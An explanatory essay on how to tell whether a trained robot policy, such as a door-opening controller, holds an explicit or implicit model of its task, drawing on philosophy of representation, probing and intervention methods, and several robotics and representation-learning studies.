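# Whether a Trained Robot Has a Model of Its Task, and How to Tell

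## What an explicit or an implicit model would be in a trained robot

A robot can learn to open doors by practice. Engineers place an arm in front of a door, or thousands of simulated doors, and a training program reinforces movements that open the door. After enough attempts, the arm reaches for the handle, turns it and pulls, and it may also succeed on doors it did not train on. Nobody has programmed anything about doors into its software, not even that a door hangs on hinges or that the handle travels along an arc.

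Training may have given such a robot a model of the door. The control program would then contain information about where the hinge is, or how far the door has swung, and use it to select movements. Alternatively, training may have produced only movements that suit doors, with nothing in the program that represents a hinge. Both kinds of robot can open an ordinary door, but they may behave very differently with an unusual one, which is much of why people care about the distinction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, observe that the crucial question in these debates is often whether good performance has any chance of carrying over to conditions beyond the test.

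Researchers tend to ask whether a trained robot has an "explicit" or an "implicit" model. Both words have several meanings, and a robot can have an explicit model in one sense but not another.

### How a robot learns a skill

Training changes the robot's policy, the function that turns what the robot senses into its next action. In most learning robots today the policy is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the units compute for a particular input, so they change with every camera frame. Some networks also have a recurrent state, which is a set of numbers carried forward from one moment to the next that serves as a memory. A robot opening a door can use this memory to estimate how heavy the door is from half a second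 of pulling, since a photograph doesn't show the weight.

In reinforcement learning, the designers specify a reward, a number that scores what happens, such as 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. The robot tries actions, and the training program adjusts the weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Model-free reinforcement learning has no component built to predict the environment. Model-based reinforcement learning adds one, so the robot can predict what a pull will do before it pulls the door. The designers may write this model themselves, as with the rules of a board game, or train it as a separate module. Either way, as Li and colleagues remark, it is clear where the model is, because the designers chose where to put it.

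"Model-free" describes only the training method, though, and the finished network may still contain a model. Li and colleagues cite 2023 work by Erik Wijmans and others that reported evidence of map-like representations in navigation agents trained without a built-in model.

Imitation learning needs no reward. People steer the arm through a task while a computer records the sensor readings and the arm's actions, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded actions. Developers often train vision-language-action models (VLAs) this way. These are large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", and output robot actions. Many groups train and test VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop manipulation tasks that supplies an instruction and recorded demonstrations for each task.

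### What "explicit" can mean

Take a single fact about a single door: the hinge is on the left.

An engineer who calls this fact explicit may mean that the software has a part made to hold it, perhaps a variable named "hinge side" or a separate network meant to output the door's geometry. Anyone can check this in the design documents without an experiment, but finding out whether the part does its job takes more than the documents. Li and colleagues note that networks called "world models" in reinforcement learning need not contain a world model as the paper defines one.

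People who study the insides of trained networks usually call a fact explicit if a simple calculation can extract it from a known place in the network. Suppose an experimenter records the activations of one layer while the robot faces a few hundred doors, half of them hinged on the left. If a weighted sum of those activations separates left-hinged from right-hinged doors, including doors that weren't used to choose the weights, then the hinge side is explicit in that layer.

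A stricter meaning is that the rest of the policy uses the fact. To check this, the experimenter changes the activations to match those for a right-hinged door, while leaving the door and the camera alone. If the policy uses the fact, the arm should start to pull along the arc of a right-hinged door and fail to open the real one.

A robot can have a model in one of these senses without having one in the others. A variable made to store the hinge side may have no effect on the rest of the policy. Information that can be read from the policy's internal state may go unused. The policy may also use information that is spread too widely for a simple probe to find. And a robot can open the door without a model in any of the three senses. For example, a springy arm can grip the handle, pull gently and give way sideways wherever the door resists. It will follow the arc of a left-hinged or a right-hinged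 door equally well because the door guides the hand, and no state inside it differs between the two doors before the pull begins. This is merely implicit competence, which means behaviour that suits the task although the policy doesn't represent the relevant information.

On real doors, the handle is normally on the side away from the hinge, so a reader that seems to find the hinge may have found the handle instead. An experimenter needs doors with the handle in the middle to tell whether the network contains the hinge's position or the handle's.

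### Dennett's calculator

In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. As Spitzer explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a system represents something explicitly when it physically stores an object that stands for that thing and can interpret and use the object. It represents something implicitly when its explicit representations imply it. For example, a robot that stores "the handle is on the right" and "hinges are opposite handles" implicitly represents the hinges as being on the left, even if it never draws that conclusion.

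Tacit representation is built into how a system works. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which adds 2 and 2 correctly without consulting a stored rule that 2 + 2 = 4, because engineers laid out its circuits so that their operation conforms to arithmetic. A calculator that looked up its answers in a table would produce the same sums, but from explicit entries. The springy arm is like the pocket calculator. People who say that a robot has an "implicit model" of doors often mean something close to what Dennett calls "tacit", not what he calls "implicit".

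Spitzer argues that a tacit representation does count as a representation, using the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which a representation must carry information about something and have the function of carrying it. On this view, the calculator's circuits meet both conditions because engineers designed them to embody arithmetic. Ramsey (2009), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, argues against counting such dispositions as representations, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks described his own robots as doing without representation. Part of this dispute is about the word "representation", since nobody disagrees about what the circuits do. For the robot, it is more useful to ask whether anything inside it changes with the door. The adding circuit is the same whatever numbers one types in, but anything that represents this door's hinge has to differ between a left-hinged door and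 a right-hinged one.

That difference corresponds to the one between weights and activations. O'Brien and Opie (1997), in *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness*, hold that a neural network represents information explicitly in its stable patterns of activation, which last only until the next input. The network stores long-term information inexplicitly in its weights, because every weight contributes to everything the network is disposed to do and no piece of information has its own place. They add that the information in the weights shapes every response without first becoming explicit, whereas an unstated implication in a conventional symbolic program has no effect until the program derives it.

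If a trained policy contains the general fact that doors swing in arcs, that fact may well be in the weights. The weights are the same for all doors, so the fact that a particular door has its hinge on the left must be in the activations or the recurrent state. Experiments that read activations are suited to finding facts about the current door, but they can easily miss the general knowledge.

Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, uses this point to argue against a common hope in the study of neural networks, that a long enough catalogue of readable features would describe everything a network does. A chess player may well have an internal picture of the board, but something still has to use that picture to pick a move, and at some stage the explanation must end in machinery that works without a further picture. A network could therefore get the knight's move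 right through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, without any feature that represents how knights move. Smith's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. When it prefers a move because a very deep search favoured it, there may be nowhere inside the program where anyone could read the reason. In the door example, too, even if the hinge side is explicit in one layer, whatever turns "left" into the correct pull may be tacit.

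### Kirsh and the cost of access

Dennett's scheme sorts information into kinds, whereas Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, made explicitness a matter of how quickly a system can get at information and use it. In Kirsh's later example, the numeral "5" gives the number five explicitly, while "the fifth root of 3125" gives it less explicitly, because the reader has to work it out. The amount of work depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the powers of 5 hardly has to calculate.

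According to *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005), Kirsh began with the features that make written words seem explicit. A word has a definite location, it keeps its meaning when it moves, that meaning is determinate, and a reader of the language grasps it directly. Kirsh doubted that mental representations literally share these features and replaced them with conditions on processing. The system must be able to separate symbols easily, identify each one trivially, and read it in constant time, which does not grow with the size of the problem. What a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off within that time.

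Kirsh's view fits the case of a camera image well. An image of a door contains information about which side the hinges are on, but recovering it takes a lot of computation. If an activation is positive for left-hinged doors and negative for right-hinged ones, a single comparison recovers the same fact. On Kirsh's view, a network that converts the image into that activation has made the fact more explicit, although it has added no information.

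Steiner objects that ease of access is a property of the system's abilities, not of the thing that carries the information. A specialised part of a system may hold information that drives behaviour but that no other part can reach, and it seems odd to deny that this information is explicit. The criterion also blurs the difference between information the system could access now and information active in it now. For information to be explicit, Steiner instead requires a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content at that moment. The structure may spread over many units and share some of them with other structures, as long as it does not coincide entirely with the structure for another content. This suits neural networks, in which one unit often takes part in several patterns.

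Kirsh's idea concerns how much computation the system itself needs to extract information, but experimenters who borrow it use a reader, which measures how much computation the experimenters need. The two are related because the next layer of a neural network begins by computing weighted sums of activations. That layer could therefore extract in one step anything a weighted sum can extract, though it may not do so.

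### A definition that experiments can check

Li and colleagues turn these ideas into a definition. Let W be the world, in this case the door and its surroundings. The sensors, α, turn the world into an input X. The policy f turns X into an output Y, the motor commands. Now cut the network at some layer, so that a front part f₁ computes the activations Z from the input and a back part f₂ computes the output from Z. Finally let M be a simplified description of the world, which for the hinge has just two values, left and right. The layer contains a world model M if there is a function φ₁ from the world to M and a function g from the activations to M such that

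φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where the small circles mean that one applies the functions from right to left. The left side is what a person does by looking at the door and naming the hinge side. The right side takes the longer route through the sensors, the front part of the network and the reader g. If both routes give the same answer, at least to a good approximation, the layer contains the model.

As it stands, this is too easy to satisfy. A complex enough g could compute the hinge side from a layer that only copied the camera image. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. The class for g is often the linear functions (weighted sums), while the class for φ₁ may include any function a person can readily describe. They also add conditions to exclude trivial cases.

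A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could extract M from the raw input. If every left-hinged door in a simulator stood against a darker wall, a weighted sum of pixels would reveal the hinge side, so finding the hinge side in the activations would not show that the network had learned it. Raw input can also contain more of the state than one expects. Li and colleagues point to a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. For a system whose state consists of n numbers, 2n + 1 successive readings of one suitable quantity are generally enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. The state of a freely swinging door is its angle and speed, so five readings could suffice. A policy that receives a short history of sensor readings may therefore already have much of the door's state in its input.

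The model is *emergent* if no simple function could extract M from the output either. If one could, the task more or less forces the network to contain the information. This condition is hard for robots to meet, because once a hand is pulling a door along an arc, the hinge side can be read from its motor commands. A door with a central handle can avoid this problem. While the hand is still moving toward the handle, a policy could send the same commands for left-hinged and right-hinged doors. If the activations already differ between the two, the commands do not explain the difference.

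Neither condition guarantees that the model does anything. For that Li and colleagues define a *causal* world model. One picks some aspect A of the output, such as the direction of the pull, and a function h that reads this aspect off the motor commands. The model is causal if some function φ₂ predicts the aspect from M alone:

h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

The aspect must vary, because otherwise the equation would also hold for a robot that always pulls the same way. If M determines the entire output rather than one aspect of it, the model is causally complete, which they expect mainly in small artificial tasks. They also allow a world model to be *local*, operating only in some situations, and suspect that this is the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

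The definition does not depend on behaviour. A program with a table of every move sequence in tic-tac-toe could predict the next board perfectly, but Li and colleagues see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. A network can also meet the definition without its model explaining everything it does. For example, a network that learned the board game Othello has an internal board state that researchers can read, but later studies found that it also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

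### The door now and the door after a pull

The definition covers only the present state of the world. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. This is a large omission for robots, because many people who say a robot "has a model" mean that it can predict what a movement will do.

The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, find no consensus on what a world model is and trace some of the disagreement to this point. Some researchers want a world model to interpret the present situation, others want it to roll the situation forward. In the standard notation, sₜ is the state of the environment at time t, aₜ the action, and oₜ the partial observation that the robot receives. The transition function

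P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. "The hinge is on the left and the door is 20 degrees open" describes sₜ. "If the hand pulls this hard for a tenth of a second, the door will be 23 degrees open" describes a transition. A policy could contain the former and act on it without computing anything like the latter.

The Shanghai team consider understanding the present the main goal and prediction a means to it. They also argue that competent behaviour requires an internal belief about the true state, because that state is usually hidden. The springy arm is a counterexample to this as a general rule, but the claim is more plausible for tasks that extend over time and in which early observations matter later.

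Evidence that a robot predicts the future needs extra care. If a robot always opens the closed doors it faces, a door that is closed now will usually be open in three seconds, so a probe that seems to read the door's future state from the robot's activations may only be reading its current state. Convincing evidence would need to show that the activations differ with the action the robot is considering and match what each action would cause.

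### Probes and interventions

The usual tool for finding readable information is a probe, a small separate model that experimenters train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The policy itself stays unchanged. Write z for the list of d activations in a layer. A linear probe computes

m̂ = w · z + b = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

where m̂ is the probe's estimate and the numbers w and b belong to the probe. To read the hinge side, one can code left as +1 and right as −1, record activations for many doors, and choose w and b to minimise the sum of (m − m̂)² over those doors, with m the true value. A positive m̂ then counts as "left". The score that matters is the one on doors held back from this fitting. With equal numbers of both kinds, guessing gives 50 per cent.

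Even a linear probe has many weights to fit when a layer has thousands of activations, so it may find a weighted sum that picks out a fact the network does not use. Careful experimenters therefore also run control tasks, but these cannot show that the policy uses what the probe reads. Li and colleagues explain why with a simple example. Suppose the activations fall into two groups, and the hinge side can be read perfectly from one group, but the back part of the network takes its input only from the other. The probe would score 100 per cent, yet erasing everything it reads would not change any of the robot's movements, because the information is encoded but unused.

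An intervention tests for use directly. The experimenter changes the activations on purpose and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. With a linear probe in hand, the smallest change that moves its reading from m̂ to a chosen value m* is

z′ = z + ((m* − m̂) / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the probe's weights. The experimenter then compares the action f₂(z′) with the original action f₂(z). For a left-hinged door one would set m* to −1 and watch whether the pull shifts towards the arc of a right-hinged door.

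The best-known early example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activation of a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. As Li and colleagues recount, fixing that unit at zero made the network produce negative text, and fixing it at one made the text positive. The unit influenced the tone but did not determine which character came next.

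Interventions can also mislead. A network may hold the same information in several layers, so changing one layer can have no effect even if the policy uses that information. Li and colleagues warn that in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, an effective intervention may require changes at several layers. A large change can also push the activations into a range that no real door would produce, so the prediction has to be specific. If the arm pulls along the wrong arc, that is evidence that the policy was using the hinge side, but if it merely jerks or lets go of the handle, the change may just have disrupted the network.

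## Robots that open doors and are judged by success alone

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016) trained two robot arms at Google to pull open a door. They used model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the door. The arms learned in about two and a half hours, without human demonstrations or practice in simulation. The researchers judged whether the arms had learned the task only by whether the door opened.

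### What the arms received and what they learned

Twenty times a second, the network took in 21 numbers and output a speed for each of the arm's seven joints. The numbers were the joints' angles and speeds, the position of the hand, and a four-number reading from an orientation sensor on the back of the door. The network received no images. The door stayed in one place throughout because the researchers had no way to reposition it automatically between attempts.

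The network had little to infer about the door. The sensor already supplied the door's angle, so an experimenter who found that angle in the activations might only have found a copy of an input. The hinge position and the door's width never varied, so training could encode them in the weights. The network also had no recurrent state, so it could not build up an estimate during a pull.

The reward at each step was

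r = −c₁ d(h, e) + c₂ (d₀ − d(q\*, q)) − c₃ ‖a‖²

Here e is the position of the hand, h is the position of the handle when the door is shut, q is the door's orientation and q\* its orientation when open. The function d measures distance, d₀ is the value of d(q\*, q) for the closed door, a is the action, and the designers choose the constants c. The reward was higher when the hand was near the handle and when the door swung the right way, and lower when the arm moved fast. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this reward guided the learning and that a plain success signal would have made the task much harder.

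Q-learning trains a network to estimate the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards count for less. Gu and colleagues used a discount γ of 0.98 per step, so at 20 steps a second a reward five seconds away kept about 13 per cent of its value. For each recorded movement from s to a next state s′ with reward r, the training program computes a target

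y = r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′))

where μ(s′) is the action the policy would choose next. It then adjusts the weights to reduce (Q(s, a) − y)². The method is off-policy, which means that it can also learn from movements made by older versions of the policy. That saves a lot of time when every attempt occupies a real arm.

To act, the robot needs the action with the highest Q-value. A program can compare a handful of moves one by one, but seven joint speeds have infinitely many combinations. The normalized advantage function avoids the search by restricting the shape of Q:

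Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½ (a − μ(s))ᵀ P(s) (a − μ(s))

V(s) is the value of the state if the robot takes its preferred action μ(s), and P(s) is a positive-definite matrix. The subtracted term is therefore zero at μ(s) and grows in every direction away from it. For a single joint with V = 10, μ = 0.3 and P = 4, the preferred speed of 0.3 scores 10, and a speed of 0.8 scores 10 − ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 9.5. The best action is always μ(s), which the network outputs directly.

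Both arms collected data to train the same Q-function. Each arm ran the current policy with some random variation and sent every step, including the next state, to a shared store called a replay buffer. A central computer drew random batches from the store and updated the weights about 100 times a second without waiting for the arms. Each arm copied the latest policy at the start of its next attempt.

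The policy reached a 100 per cent success rate in about 2.5 hours with two arms and well over four hours with one. The final policy opened the door in 20 consecutive trials, but a policy that succeeds 86 per cent of the time would do the same about one time in 20.

Gu and colleagues also compared policies in simulation, where the door's position varied within a 20 by 10 cm rectangle. A nearly linear policy averaged 5 per cent success at pulling the door open, while the neural network reached 100. They suggest that hooking the handle in different places, turning it and then pulling was too complex for the nearly linear policy to learn. The comparison shows that the task needs a flexible policy, but not that it needs a model.

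### What a Q-function predicts

A Q-function predicts a sum of rewards, not what the door will do, so having a good one doesn't show that a robot has learned a model of the door. Suppose one pull would leave the door at 25 degrees with the hook slipping off, and another would leave it at 20 degrees with a firm hold. If the expected rewards add up to the same total, the correct Q-value is the same for both pulls, but a transition function would have to give them different next states.

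The next state enters the training through the target y, but only after the network has reduced it to the single number Q(s′, μ(s′)). The training error therefore does not measure whether the network can predict the door's next angle. Since the return depends on where the door goes, a network might still compute something like that angle in its hidden layers to produce an accurate Q-value. Gu and colleagues measured success, reward and training speed, and did not look for such a computation.

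### From one door to many

A policy trained on one door can succeed by fitting only that door. Urakami, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2019) measured this problem in *DoorGym*, a simulator that generates doors with random knobs and physical properties. A policy trained on one door opened it 92 per cent of the time but opened randomised doors only 50 per cent of the time, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of each knob. Training on randomised doors raised the second figure to 95 per cent. On a real door, where the policy had to locate the knob with cameras, it succeeded in 59 of 100 attempts. An attempt counted as a success once the door had opened by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

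DoorMan, a policy for a walking humanoid robot, also learned entirely in simulation. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025), by a team from NVIDIA and three universities, reports tests of the policy on real doors not used in its training.

They first trained a teacher policy with privileged information that a real robot would not have. The simulator gave it the robot's exact position relative to the door, each hand's exact position relative to the handle, and the contact forces on the hands. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for each stage, from walking up to the door to passing through it.

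The student, the policy that runs on the real robot, receives colour images and readings of the robot's own joints and motion. A vision network condenses each image, and the result passes through a two-layer recurrent memory with 512 units per layer before further layers compute target joint angles. The student learned in simulation to match the action that the teacher would have taken in each situation the student reached. Its success rate in simulation levelled off at 50 to 70 per cent, while the teachers reached 80 to 90, because the teachers acted on facts that the student could not observe.

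Xue and colleagues then improved the student by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, with a reward based mainly on whether the attempt succeeded. Their method, group relative policy optimization, runs a batch of attempts and gives attempt i the score

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where Rᵢ is its total reward. If 6 attempts out of 10 succeed, and one ignores the small penalties for jerky movement, each success scores about +0.8 and each failure about −1.2. Training makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely, whatever the network represented when it produced them. Success in simulation rose to between 81 and 86 per cent. The student also began to do things the teacher had never demonstrated, such as keeping the handle in the centre of the camera's view.

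In the real-world evaluation, the robot started a metre in front of the door and had to reach a point a metre beyond the frame. DoorMan succeeded in 83 per cent of trials. Expert teleoperators, who steered the same robot through the same low-level controller using a virtual-reality headset, succeeded in 80 per cent, and novices with less than a day's experience succeeded in 60 per cent. DoorMan also took 23 to 24 per cent less time than the experts and about 32 per cent less than the novices.

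The human scores are a good reason not to use success to measure whether a controller has a model of doors. Novice teleoperators know that doors swing on hinges, yet they failed four times in ten. According to Xue and colleagues, teleoperators often misjudged the force of the springs in the handle and hinge, and the headset could not give them the feedback they needed.

DoorMan still seems more likely than the Google policy to have learned an internal model. It trained on doors that were 0.8 to 1.1 m wide, weighed 80 to 120 kg, were hinged on the left or right, and varied in resistance. Its recurrent memory could build up an estimate of a door's resistance as the robot pushes. The network has no output for that estimate, unlike a door policy from ETH Zurich that was trained to estimate the kind of door.

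The paper does not settle whether DoorMan's memory holds anything of the sort. Its experiments measure success, completion time and training progress, and include no probes or interventions on the activations. On their project page, Xue and colleagues give examples of failures in which the robot misjudges a distance, gets stuck on the door frame or meets an "unmodeled articulation state". That last phrase probably refers to something missing from the simulator, not from the network. The abstract of the CVPR conference version of *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* mentions no study of the network's internals. Neither does the abstract of Tairan He's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Sim-to-Real Learning for General-Purpose Humanoid Skills* (2026), which also covers DoorMan.

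### An illustration: three controllers and a narrower door

An invented example shows how controllers that work differently can have the same success rate. Three controllers open a door whose handle is 0.8 m from the hinge:

- The replaying controller moves the hand along a stored arc with a radius of 0.8 m.
- The yielding controller is the springy arm described earlier, which pulls straight out from the wall and gives way sideways.
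- The estimating controller works out where the hinge is and moves the hand along a circle around it.

On this door, all three succeed every time.

Now swap in a narrower door, whose handle is 0.6 m from the hinge. Let y be the distance the hand has pulled straight out from the wall, and x the distance it has moved sideways towards the hinge. A handle at distance r from its hinge stays on the circle (r − x)² + y² = r², so

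x = r − √(r² − y²)

After 40 cm of pull, the stored arc has moved the hand 0.8 − √0.48 = 0.107 m sideways. The real handle should have moved 0.6 − √0.20 = 0.153 m, so the stored arc is about 4.6 cm off. Letting the door swing further would not bring the handle to the hand, because the hand is now 63.5 cm from the hinge and the handle stays 60 cm from it. A stiff arm will lose its grip or stall. The yielding controller still succeeds because the door pushes its hand onto the right path, and the estimating controller succeeds by using the new circle.

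This failure is more likely to show up when the door has to open farther. At DoorGym's threshold of 0.2 radians, the stored arc is about 3 mm off on the narrower door. A slightly loose grip would make up for that error, so the replaying controller would pass. DoorMan's robot had to walk through the doorway, which takes a much wider opening. But DoorMan's training doors had handles between 0.70 and 1.06 m from the hinge, so the 0.6 m door would be new to it too.

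Changing the door, like moving the objects in a perturbation benchmark, can reveal that a robot is replaying a stored movement. It does not distinguish the yielding controller from the estimating one, since both can open the changed door. An experimenter can tell them apart by removing the force that guides the hand. Suppose the handle comes off the door after a pull of y = 20 cm, when it has moved x = 3.4 cm sideways. The estimating controller can calculate the radius from these distances as r = (x² + y²) / 2x = 0.6 m. Over the next 20 cm of pull, it carries the loose handle another 11.8 cm sideways, along the circle the door would have followed. The yielding controller moves straight out because there is no longer a sideways force on the hand. A controller that merely kept moving in its last direction would drift 7.1 cm sideways, so the test can also distinguish a controller that stores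 only a direction from one that stores the circle.

An experimenter could tell the two controllers apart without breaking the door by trying to change the stored radius from 0.6 to 0.8 m during an ordinary pull. The estimating controller should start to pull towards the wider arc, but the yielding controller has no stored radius to change.

### The same picture from different networks

Real networks can also produce the same output in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs that pixel's colour, so running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Plotting a single hidden unit's activation at every pixel produces an image of what that unit computes.

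One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing favourites from 15 variants at a time, with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues' main example is a network that draws a skull. To make the second network in that pair, they converted the Picbreeder network to a standard layered form and gave that layout random weights. They then trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, and the two skulls look the same.

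The networks look very different inside. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the Picbreeder network, which also has separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder network made the skull open its mouth or wink, while changes to the copy's weights distorted the image and almost always broke its symmetry. The contrast was similar for images of a butterfly and an apple.

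They call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles a single regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*. A fractured door policy might have unrelated machinery for left-hinged and right-hinged doors, even though they are mirror images. A probe might still find the position of the hinge in such a policy. Fracture concerns how a network organises what it has learned, so finding fracture does not show that the network has no model.

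### How far the image networks generalise

The skulls are good evidence that a network's output alone does not determine how it works inside. Kumar and colleagues also propose, more broadly, that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured networks, including large ones, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

One reason for doubt is that each copy learned only one image, so it gained little from using one representation for both halves of the skull. A policy that practises on thousands of doors might do better by reusing one mechanism for all of them. Kumar and colleagues write that a network trained on many skulls might come to represent their symmetry once, or might just accumulate more fractured pieces while its error falls. They leave the experiment to future work.

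Their evidence from larger models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, an early language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They concede that the improvement could mean that GPT-4 has a single procedure for adding, or only that its separate procedures now cover more cases.

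Unlike a robot, the image networks also have no memory and no physical world that responds to their output, and they compute each pixel separately. Kumar and colleagues note that convolutional networks and transformers share weights in different ways, which could reduce fracture or make it worse.

Another objection is that individual units are only one way to divide up a layer, and a combination of units might be symmetrical even if no single unit is. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the layers using principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The copy looked slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the Picbreeder network. They also varied the weights along random directions, which does not depend on singling out individual units, and found the same contrast.

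The Picbreeder networks are also an unusual standard of comparison, because people selected them over many generations. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, point out this limitation and show that gradient descent can produce a partly unified organisation. When they kept a Picbreeder network's sparse wiring and retrained its remaining weights, partly symmetrical features appeared. They got a similar result by repeatedly removing near-duplicate units from a dense network, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343. The results were best at a particular depth, which differed from image to image, and other pruning methods failed. In simple layered networks, the only kind they tested, fracture therefore depends on the network's design as well as on gradient descent.

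Changing the training objective can also help. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty that grows when a second network cannot compress and reconstruct the first network's activations. The first network still drew almost the same butterfly, but its hidden units became more regular. In a separate test, a small transformer learned division modulo 97, which means finding the number z for which y times z leaves the same remainder as x when divided by 97. The best version of the penalty let it generalise in about a twelfth of the training steps it otherwise needed.

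Some evidence suggests that these hidden differences affect later behaviour. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) compared networks built by hand to compute the V-shaped function y = |x| with networks trained from scratch to fit it. They trained both kinds further on the right half only, repeatedly switching to a different slope and back, and measured the error on the left half. The hand-built networks, which have a unified organisation, forgot substantially less than the trained ones, provided that the new slope was not too far from the old. Picbreeder's image networks had a similar advantage over networks trained from scratch. Lehman and Stanley also co-authored the Kumar and Sheppard papers, so most of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators, and none of it involves a robot. A comparable experiment on doors would train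 two equally successful policies further on stiff left-hinged doors, then test them on right-hinged ones.

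## A door-opening robot trained to estimate the kind of door

*Learning to Open and Traverse Doors with a Legged Manipulator* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged ANYmal robot with an arm that opens doors and walks through them without being told whether to push or pull. As the robot works, its network outputs what it has inferred about the door, which DoorMan's network does not. This output is a probability for each of four kinds of door: push or pull, with the hinge on the left or the right. It is easy to compare this estimate with the robot's movements, but much harder to establish that the movements depend on it.

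The policy runs 50 times a second. It sets target angles for the six joints of the arm, which ends in a hook, and the body's forward, sideways and turning speeds. A separate trained network moves the legs to match those speeds. The policy receives readings of the robot's own posture and motion and the positions of the handle and the doorway, but no images. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the robot can learn whether to push or pull a door only by handling it.

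### The teacher and the student

Like DoorMan, the policy learned from a teacher in simulation. The teacher was trained with reinforcement learning and received privileged information: the kind of door, the mass of the panel, the angles and speeds of the hinge and the handle, the torques resisting each, and whether the robot had reached the stage of walking through. The simulated doors were 0.8 to 1.0 m wide and weighed 15 to 75 kg, with up to 30 newton-metres of resistance at the hinge.

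Part of the difference between push and pull doors was in the reward. At pull doors, the teacher received extra reward for moving its body and hook around the open panel, because it did not learn to do this when rewarded only for progress through the doorway.

The student is a recurrent network that receives only noisy versions of the measurements available on the real robot. It simultaneously learned to imitate the teacher's actions and to estimate most of the privileged information, which only the teacher received.

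### Two losses on one memory

A loss is a number that measures error, which training tries to reduce. The imitation loss compares each part of the student's action, a, with the teacher's, a\*. Zhang and colleagues used the Smooth L1 loss, which in its usual form is

ℓ(e) = ½e² if |e| < 1, and |e| − ½ otherwise

where e = a − a\*. Small errors count by their square, and large ones only in proportion to their size.

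This loss never mentions the kind of door, but it still pushes the student to work it out. Suppose that, once the handle is turned, the teacher drives forwards at 0.4 m/s at push doors and backwards at 0.4 m/s at pull doors. If the student's readings so far fit a push door three times out of four, the speed with the lowest average loss is

0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2 m/s

If a push door is as likely as not, the student's best action is zero. The best action therefore depends on how likely a push door is, and the student has to estimate that from its memory or its current readings. The imitation loss does not reward it for remembering anything that would not change its actions. If the teacher acts the same way on a 40 kg door and a 45 kg door, the student can ignore the difference.

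The second loss is an auxiliary estimation loss, so called because it trains the network on something other than its main task. A linear layer, the decoder, turns the student's internal state into estimates of the door's mass, joint angles, torques and position. Smooth L1 measures the errors in these. For the kind of door, the decoder outputs four probabilities, and the loss is the cross-entropy

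L = −ln p(k)

where p(k) is the probability it gives to the true kind, k. An even guess of 25 per cent costs 1.39. Giving the true kind 95 per cent costs 0.05, and giving it 5 per cent costs 3.0.

The estimation loss directly trains the memory to keep the mass and the torques in a form that a weighted sum can extract, whether or not the robot needs them to choose its actions. A good estimate of the mass would therefore show that this training worked, but the robot might still not use that estimate when it acts.

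### Forty trials on a real door

Zhang and colleagues ran the student on the real robot without further training. It opened one spring-loaded door in all 40 trials, and got through in all 20 from the pull side and 18 of 20 from the push side. In the two failures, the robot got caught on the side of the doorway, which stuck out because the test door, unlike the simulated ones, had no walls around it. Neither failure came from a wrong guess about push or pull.

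The robot relied on external cameras to locate the handle. In these trials, a motion-capture system with fixed cameras measured the positions of the handle and the doorway. In other tests, an external camera tracked a printed marker, called an AprilTag, on the door. The policy performed notably worse with marker tracking. In one failure, delayed measurements led the robot to let go of the handle and try to grasp it again.

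The robot also recovered when a chair blocked the door, when a person pushed on it, and when someone pulled the robot with a rope, although its training included no random pushes or pulls. Zhang and colleagues attribute this recovery to the student's own mistakes in training. For instance, when the student missed the handle, the teacher's next actions showed it how to try again.

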